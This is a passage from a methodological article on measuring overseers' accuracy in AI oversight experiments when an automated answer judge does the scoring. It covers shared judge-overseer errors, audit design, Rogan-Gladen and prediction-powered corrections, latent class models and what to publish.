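The effect on sensitivity depends on how common conflicts are. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of matching answers when the reference conflicts with its own answer. If they conflict on 5% of questions, s falls by 4 points. If they conflict on 30%, which is possible with very hard questions, s falls by 24 points. But 80% may be too high for such questions, because the replacements in the study were often obviously wrong and the effect was stronger for better-known facts. A judge's own answer to an obscure question is more likely to be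 wrong, but it may also influence the verdict less.

The study didn't include overseers, so it can't show how many of these errors an overseer would share. Shared errors could also hide the opposite bias. In the earlier example with s = 0.90 and f = 0.02, the judge wrongly rejected 70 of 700 correct answers, and independent errors raised the overseer's measured false-acceptance rate from 20% to 33.5%. The overseer also wrongly rejected 70 correct answers. If 50 of these were among the 70 the judge rejected, the two biases would nearly cancel, and the measured rate would be 21.6%, close to the true 20%.

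### How much protection a reference gives

A reference may ease these worries by limiting how much the judge relies on its own opinions. Krumdick and colleagues' results support this, since a human-written reference greatly improved GPT-4o's marking on questions it had itself answered wrongly. In the swap tests, even judges that often rejected matching answers were less likely to accept answers that contradicted the reference.

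A very accurate judge doesn't need to be independent of the overseer. Measured accuracy can't differ from true accuracy by more than the judge's overall error rate, because only the judge's mistakes can change whether the overseer is marked right or wrong. If the judge is wrong about 1% of answers, shared errors can add at most one percentage point to the overseer's measured accuracy. If f were 1% instead of 10% in the original example, the judge would make only three mistakes. Even if the overseer shared all three, its measured false-acceptance rate would be 19.2%, close to the true 20%.

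This protection fails when the reference is wrong. If a GPT model drafts the references and another GPT model is the overseer, both may make the same mistake. A judge that matches answers perfectly will then mark the overseer's wrong answer correct. Replacing the judge with a model from another family won't reveal the problem, because the new judge will match answers to the same wrong reference, so someone has to check the references to find it.

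### Checking for shared errors

Experimenters can start by re-marking all the answers with a judge from a different model family. If the difference between arms changes a lot, at least one judge is treating the arms differently. An unchanged difference is only weak reassurance when both judges are frontier models, since these often share errors. A rule-based script is a better second judge where it can mark the answers, because its mistakes come mostly from notation rather than from errors about the subject.

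An open-weight model may also be more independent, but it may be less accurate. In one of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, open-weight judges were right 66% of the time and frontier judges 89%. Suppose the experimenter in the original example switched from a judge with f = 0.10 and a correlation of 0.42 to one with f = 0.30 and a correlation of 0.07. The measured false-acceptance rate would rise from 14.4% to 18.2%, closer to the true 20%, but measured accuracy would fall from 88.2% to 82.4%, further from the true 87%. The weaker judge is therefore more useful as a second opinion alongside the original judge than as a replacement for it.

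It is also important to compare the judges separately for each arm or overseer. Suppose two overseers and two judges come from model families A and B, and the measured accuracies are:

| | Judge from family A | Judge from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer from family A | 89% | 85% |
| Overseer from family B | 84% | 86% |

Judge A scores overseer A four points higher than judge B does, but scores overseer B two points lower. A judge that was simply more lenient would usually raise both scores. This pattern suggests that each judge favours the overseer from its own family, though it doesn't show which judge's scores are more accurate. When the overseers are people, the experimenter should check whether the judge is from the same family as the AI system that assists them.

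Finding out how many errors the overseer and judge share requires auditing answers on which they agree. Having experts review only the disagreements saves time but can make the accuracy estimate worse. In the example with 24 shared errors, the overseer and judge disagree on 112 answers. Experts who reviewed all of these would find 6 on which the overseer was right and the judge wrong. Crediting the overseer for those 6 would raise its measured accuracy from 88.8% to 89.4%, further from the true 87%, because the review would miss all 24 shared errors.

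The audit should therefore sample from four groups in each arm: answers that the judge and the overseer both accepted, answers that both rejected, and the two kinds of disagreement. In the example, both accept 654 answers, of which 24 (3.7%) are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would accept 636, of which 6 (0.9%) would be wrong. A sample of 300 answers that both accepted would contain about 11 wrong ones in the example, compared with about 3 if the errors were independent. Correct answers that both rejected are also shared errors.

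After weighting the results to represent the whole experiment, the experimenter can compare the number of shared errors with what chance would produce. For wrong answers, the expected number is the judge's false matches times the overseer's false acceptances, divided by the number of wrong answers. In the example, this is 30 × 60/300, or 6, so the 24 shared errors are four times as many as expected. The experts should mark these answers without help from an AI system in the judge's or overseer's family, because that system may make the same errors.

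## Correcting the estimate and reporting what remains uncertain

An audit can expose a bad judge. The experimenter can also use its estimates of s and f to work backwards from the measured accuracy to the true one.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In answer scoring, measured accuracy is m = f + (s − f) × p. Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the audit of 1,000 answers, the judge accepted 700, s was 672/732 (0.918) and f was 28/268 (0.104). The corrected accuracy is therefore

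p = (0.700 − 0.104) / (0.918 − 0.104) = 73.2%.

The audit table already contained this number, since it estimated 672 + 60 = 732 correct answers. When s and f come from a weighted audit of the same answers, the formula only rearranges the audit's numbers. The formula is useful when s and f come from another source, such as an earlier experiment with the same judge.

The formula can also return impossible values. If the judge accepted only 8% of the answers in another arm, the same s and f would give an accuracy of −3%. Researchers usually report zero in such cases, but a clearly negative result suggests that the error rates don't apply to that arm.

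### How uncertain the corrected accuracy is

The uncertainty in the 73.2% comes from the two audit samples. Accepted answers make up 70% of the total and 96% of the audited ones were correct. Rejected answers make up 30%, and 20% of the audited ones were correct. The standard error is

√(0.7² × 0.96 × 0.04/100 + 0.3² × 0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.018,

or 1.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 69.6% to 76.8%. This is slightly too wide, because the experts marked a seventh of the accepted answers and a third of the rejected ones, and nobody needs to guess about those. Allowing for this lowers the standard error to 1.6 points.

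Both figures describe only these 1,000 answers. For the overseers' accuracy on other questions of the same kind, the standard error rises to 2.1 points because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

Borrowed error rates give a less precise result. Suppose the experimenter estimates s from n_c correct answers and f from n_w wrong ones in a separate set, and the judge marks n answers in the experiment. The squared standard error is then approximately

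[m(1 − m)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/n_c + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n_w] / (s − f)².

A poor judge is hard to correct for because the correction divides by s − f, which is small when the judge is poor. When s − f is 0.2, an error of one point in m becomes an error of five points in p. If s equals f, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so m doesn't depend on the true accuracy and no correction can recover that accuracy. The table assumes a true accuracy of 73.2%, 1,000 answers in the experiment, and a separate set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

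| s | f | s − f | Standard error of corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.2 points |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 5.8 points |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 9.7 points |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20.7 points |

### An interval for language-model judges

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to language-model judges. They build their interval from the same squared standard error, but add one success and one failure to each of the two audit counts, and about two of each to the count of accepted answers. This keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when a small audit happens to find no errors.

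They tested the interval on a simulated judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, using 1,000 test answers and 200 audited ones. They tried 21 values of the true accuracy and ran 10,000 simulations for each. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors nearly cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every value.

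They also tried it on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and treated people's votes as the truth. The 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which would make them useless for most comparisons between oversight methods.

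The paper also works out how to divide a fixed number of audited answers between correct and wrong ones. After a small pilot audit, the recommended ratio is

wrong : correct = (1/m − 1) × √[f/(1 − s)].

With the running example's values, this ratio is about 0.48, or 65 wrong answers and 135 correct ones in an audit of 200. The rule suits a collection of answers that are already labelled. In a new experiment, nobody knows which answers are wrong until the experts have marked them, so the experimenter can use only the judge's verdict to choose which answers to audit. For the 1,000 answers, the best split would be 107 accepted and 93 rejected, which is hardly better than an even split. Having experts mark extra accepted answers is still worthwhile if the aim is to estimate f itself.

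If experts are going to mark 200 answers anyway, the experimenter could ignore the judge and report the experts' marks. Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected score is more precise than this, assuming the judge can mark an unlimited number of answers. With s = 0.90 and f = 0.10, the corrected score is more precise only if the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the range is 6% to 94%. With s below about 0.85 and f above 0.15, the corrected score is never more precise. They found that none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena was good enough for correction to help. Those judges had to choose the better of two responses, which is harder than matching an answer to a reference, so a good answer judge may well be accurate enough.

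### Correcting the average

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids dividing by s − f. It uses the audited answers to estimate how far the judge's average is from the experts' average, then subtracts the difference:

p = m − average of (judge's verdict − expert's verdict),

where a verdict is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". In the running example, false matches are 2.8% of all answers and false mismatches are 6.0%, so the judge's average is 3.2 points too low. Adding 3.2 to 70 gives 73.2%, as before.

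A later version, known as PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

p = share of audited answers that are correct + λ × (m − share of audited answers that the judge accepts).

Here m comes from the answers that the experts didn't mark. Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge out, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value depends on how good the judge is, so a bad judge gets little weight and the estimate relies mostly on the experts' marks.

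*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. It also proves that no method can beat PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts without further assumptions. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a judge with the running example's error rates, assuming that experts marked a simple random sample of 200 of the 1,000 answers. The standard errors include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

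| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Experts' marks alone | 3.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.6 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight (λ = 0.61) | 2.2 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse than ignoring the judge, even though this judge is fairly good. The audit of 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers gives 2.1 points, so sampling by verdict is about as efficient as PPI++ and requires only a weighted average.

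One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues emphasise, is that it still works when the audited answers come from a group with a different true accuracy, as long as s and f are the same. Suppose the experimenter reuses the audit for a second arm where the true accuracy is 50%. With the same error rates, the judge accepts 51.1% of that arm's answers. The Rogan-Gladen formula recovers 50%. Prediction-powered inference adds 3.2 points and gives 54.3%. Assuming that 96% of accepted answers and 20% of rejected ones are correct, as in the first arm, gives 58.9%.

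### When each arm needs its own audit

Reusing an audit is tempting because expert marks are expensive, but s and f must really be the same in both arms. If the experimenter corrects an arm using s and f when its real error rates are s₂ and f₂, the corrected accuracy is wrong by

[p × (s₂ − s) + (1 − p) × (f₂ − f)] / (s − f).

If an arm's true accuracy is 73.2% and sensitivity is 5 points lower than assumed, the uncorrected figure is 3.7 points lower as a result. The correction enlarges this error, making the corrected figure 4.5 points too low when s − f is 0.81 and 9.2 points too low when it is 0.40.

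Fiedler measured the damage on the MMLU-Pro questions where judges had to grade reasoning without a reference. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 when Mistral Large was the judge, in points with 95% intervals.

| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared audit | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
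| Rogan-Gladen, separate audits | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate audits | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In both subjects, correcting with the shared audit made the estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the resulting interval excluded the true value. Separate audits fixed the maths comparison but not the biology one, where s − f for Gemma 3 was only 0.09. PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overstated the lead, perhaps because the audited questions were unrepresentative.

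The maths result is more worrying for an experimenter who plans to share an audit, because the difference in s − f between the two models was small enough to be chance, so sharing would have passed a routine check. When two arms are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make one look better than the other.

Each arm should therefore have its own audit whenever the arms differ in ways that could affect how answers look, such as the AI system, the length of the answers or whether overseers can paste text. Arms differ this way in most oversight experiments. Checking whether s and f are equal across arms also requires audited answers from every arm, so sharing an audit saves little work in a first experiment. Fiedler suggests that sharing saves work later, once the experimenter has shown that a particular judge treats particular systems alike.

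Separate audits make small effects hard to establish. If two arms each have a corrected accuracy with a standard error of 1.8 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.6 points. A true gain of 2 points, about the size of debate's lead in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, would be too small to distinguish reliably from chance. A more accurate judge helps more than a better correction formula because it leaves fewer errors for the audit to estimate.

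The interval for a difference must also account for how the data were collected. If all arms use the same questions, the analysis should resample whole questions with all their answers, not individual answers. Hossain and colleagues showed the effect of ignoring this kind of grouping by comparing two sets of responses using ten judges' votes on 100 items at a time. Treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of their samples from one dataset, compared with 52% when each item was treated as one observation.

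### Estimating error rates without a known truth

Audits need experts, who may not exist for the hardest questions. Latent class models treat the truth as a hidden variable and try to estimate each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to do this with two medical tests used in two populations where the disease isn't equally common. Each population supplies three independent proportions, which gives six in total to estimate six unknowns, namely two disease rates and two error rates for each test. The method assumes that the tests have the same error rates in both populations and make independent errors given the truth. Using two arms of an oversight experiment as the populations would therefore assume that the graders' error rates are the same in both arms, which the experimenter needs to check.

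With three raters, one population is enough. Suppose an answer judge, an overseer and a third checker each accept or reject every answer from an AI system. Their verdicts can form 2³ = 8 patterns, and because the patterns' shares must add up to 100%, only seven of the shares are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the AI system's accuracy and, for each rater, the acceptance rates for correct and for wrong answers. The equations have one sensible solution if the raters' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct and every rater is better than chance.

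Shared errors break this. Each pair of raters that errs together adds two unknowns (δ for correct answers and ε for wrong ones), and there are no spare proportions with which to estimate them. The model can still produce an answer that fits perfectly. Consider again the 1,000 answers on which the judge and the overseer both accept the same 8% of the wrong ones. Add a third checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, with errors unrelated to anyone else's. Solving the seven equations gives these results:

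| | Truth | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's accuracy | 70% | 72.6% |
| Judge's false-match rate | 10% | 1.4% |
| Overseer's false-acceptance rate | 20% | 13.3% |
| Third checker's sensitivity | 90% | 87.1% |

The model estimates the other three rates correctly and reproduces all eight patterns exactly, so the problem can't be detected from the data. It treats many of the shared mistakes as correct answers that the third checker wrongly rejected. The overseer's estimated false-acceptance rate is still 13.3%, the same as from the judge's raw labels, so adding an independent rater and a statistical model did not improve this estimate.

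A fourth rater would provide 15 proportions for nine unknowns, leaving some room to estimate dependence. But the experimenter still has to decide which raters share errors and how. The US Food and Drug Administration warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that different latent class models can fit the same data equally well and give very different error rates. It recommends reporting results from several models.

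The choice of raters matters more than the choice of model. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges by the standard formula, and adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.8. A script, a person and a language model would probably work better than three language models, but confirming that their errors are independent requires some answers whose correct grades are known.

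### What free-form answers add

Latent class models need a fixed list of categories, such as the two results of a medical test or the four options of a multiple-choice question. Lee and colleagues extend their correction to any fixed number of categories by estimating how often the judge confuses each category with each of the others, which takes 20 error rates for five categories. Free-form questions have unlimited possible answers, and "704" on one question is unrelated to "704" on the next, so there is no shared set of error rates to estimate.

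The experimenter can reduce every answer to "match" or "mismatch" before fitting a model. But if three judges make this decision using the same reference, a wrong reference will mislead all three, and their agreement will count in the model as strong evidence that they are right.

The alternative is to collect answers from several people or models and group the equivalent ones. This keeps useful information, because independent solvers who are wrong often make different mistakes. If wrong answers are spread evenly over ten values, two independently wrong solvers agree only 10% of the time, whereas two wrong yes-or-no verdicts on the same answer always agree. The advantage shrinks if one mistake is common. If 60% of wrong solvers make it, two of them will agree at least 36% of the time.

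But grouping requires a rule for deciding which answers are equivalent. The rule can put equivalent answers in different groups, and if it allows a tolerance, the groups can depend on the order in which answers are processed. Because one program groups everyone's answers, its mistakes affect all the raters together and add to the dependence between raters, which the model assumes is absent. An experimenter who uses grouping should have people check a sample of pairs of answers, including pairs that the program separated.

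Some answers don't have a single true label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that marking criteria often allow several valid interpretations, while the usual way of validating a judge combines people's ratings into one label per item. Correcting the estimate doesn't settle whether a partly specified answer should count, so the experimenter has to settle that in the matching rules or report results under both readings.

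### Why reviewing only the disagreements misleads

Having experts review only the answers where the judge and the overseer disagree costs less, but in the example with 24 shared errors it moved the measured accuracy further from the truth. It also moves the false-acceptance rate further from its true value of 20%. The rate calculated from the judge's labels is 13.3%.

Even if flawless experts review every disagreement, they find only six of the judge's 30 false matches. Relabelling these raises the number of answers labelled wrong from 270 to 276. The overseer accepted 36 of the 276, so the measured rate falls to 13.0%.

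In the 1990s, medical researchers argued about this practice, which they call discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Laboratories were evaluating new DNA-based tests for chlamydia that could detect infections the older tests missed. In discrepant analysis, a laboratory runs both tests on every specimen and uses a confirmatory test only when they disagree (Lipman and Astles, 1998, *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*). Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this method makes the new test look too good, even if the confirmatory test is perfect, and said researchers should not use the method.

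After a perfect review, the only mistakes left in the labels are those where both tests were wrong, and the new test is counted as correct on every one. Its measured overall accuracy is therefore never too low, and it is too high if the tests ever err together. Even when their errors are independent, two imperfect tests will sometimes be wrong about the same specimen by chance.

Reviewing only the disagreements can reduce bias in some cases. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* describes the situation that made this practice attractive, in which the new test is more sensitive than the reference and many infected people are therefore counted as healthy. Estimates based on the uncorrected reference are then also badly biased. The same is true when an answer judge rejects many correct answers. In the earlier example with s = 0.90, f = 0.02 and independent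 errors, the overseer's measured false-acceptance rate was 33.5% instead of 20%, and reviewing every disagreement would bring it to 19.2%. But the experimenter can't tell whether they are in this situation or in the one with 24 shared errors without checking some of the agreements.

The FDA agreed with Hadgu. In its guidance, it says it knows of no valid way to estimate a test's error rates by resolving only the disagreements, and asks researchers to check at least some of the cases on which the tests agree. Some researchers still resolved only the disagreements. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* did so because of limited time and money, and settled them by a two-out-of-three vote in which the new test had one vote. The equivalent in an oversight experiment would be to let a second model break ties between the judge and the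 overseer, so that the overseer's own verdict would help decide whether it was correct.

Checking a sample of the answers on which the judge and the overseer agree solves the problem with reasonable effort. In the example with 24 shared errors, suppose we check 300 of the answers that both accepted and find that 11 are wrong. This implies 24 wrong answers among all those that both accepted. Adding these to both counts gives (36 + 24)/(276 + 24), or 20%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 25%. This calculation assumes that the answers both rejected are all wrong, as they are in this example.

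To compare the accuracy of two overseers who judged the same AI answers, experts need to mark only the answers on which the overseers' verdicts differ. On the rest, the overseers are either both right or both wrong, so experts can calculate the exact difference in overall accuracy without learning how accurate either overseer is.

### Bounds when the audit can't settle the matter

A small audit leaves a range of plausible error rates, and the experimenter can calculate the result at the extremes. The audit of 1,000 answers put s between 0.89 and 0.94 and f between 0.04 and 0.22. With m = 0.70, the corrected accuracy is highest when both rates are at their lowest and lowest when both are at their highest:

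(0.70 − 0.04)/(0.89 − 0.04) = 77.6% and (0.70 − 0.22)/(0.94 − 0.22) = 66.7%.

This is wider than the 69.6% to 76.8% interval because it assumes the worst case for both rates at once, but readers can substitute their own ranges.

The bounds on the difference between two arms depend heavily on whether the judge has the same error rates in both. Suppose the measured accuracies are 66% without help and 70% with it. If s and f are the same in both arms, the true gain is 4/(s − f) points, which lies between 4.4 and 6.0 for any values in the two ranges. If s and f can differ between arms, the gain could be anything from −6.3 to 16.5 points, so we can't conclude that help improves accuracy without an assumption about how much the judge's error rates differ.

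It can be more informative to calculate how much the judge's accuracy would have to differ between the two arms to explain the whole gain. If s = 0.92 and f = 0.10 in the arm without help, the judge's sensitivity in the other arm would have to be about 98%. Readers can then consider whether a 6-point gap in sensitivity is plausible given how the two groups wrote their answers.

Verdict scoring needs a bound on the overlap between errors as well. Let R be the number of answers the judge rejected and A the number of those that the overseer accepted. Let u be the judge's false mismatches and v its false matches, and let y and x be the numbers of each that the overseer accepted. The overseer's true false-acceptance rate is

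(A − y + x) / (R − u + v).

The audit provides u and v, but if it didn't look at the overseer's verdicts, x could be anything from 0 to v and y anything from 0 to u, within the limits set by the four verdict counts. In the example with shared errors, R = 270, A = 36, u = 0 and v = 30, so the rate is between 36/300 and 66/300, or 12% to 22%. Assuming independence would give 13.3%, but the true rate is 20%. If a conclusion holds across the whole range, the experimenter doesn't need to know the overlap. Otherwise, marking answers that the judge and the overseer both accepted will narrow the range more than any further modelling.

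### What to publish

Small choices in scoring can have large effects. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method of extracting answers can by itself change scores on the MATH test by up to 10 points. An oversight study should therefore publish:

- The answer judge's exact version and settings, including the parser, tolerance, threshold, time limit and extraction rule.
- The full prompt, if the judge is a language model, and the rule for turning its output into a verdict.
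- All reference answers, who or what wrote them, who checked them, and any changes made after seeing results. Hard test sets may need a delay or restricted access so that the answers don't end up in training data.
- Coverage in each arm, meaning how many answers received no verdict and how the analysis counted them. FDA advises against discarding unclear results and suggests calculating the outcome twice, counting them first one way and then the other.
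- The audit design, including how many answers the experts marked in each arm and whether any arms shared an audit.
- The judge's errors in each arm, as counts as well as percentages. "4 of 100" tells readers how uncertain the 4% is.
- For verdict scoring, the number of audited errors that the judge and the overseer shared.
- Raw and corrected results side by side, with the name of the correction method. Each interval needs a note on what it covers: the audit, the choice of questions, repeated runs of the judge, or a combination.
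- The range of results under other plausible values of s, f and the overlap, particularly if the direction of the main finding changes.
- A file with one row per answer, containing the question, the arm, the overseer's response, the extracted answer, the reference, the judge's raw output and verdict, the overseer's verdict where there is one, and each expert's mark before discussion. With this file, other researchers can run a better judge on the same answers and recalculate everything else.
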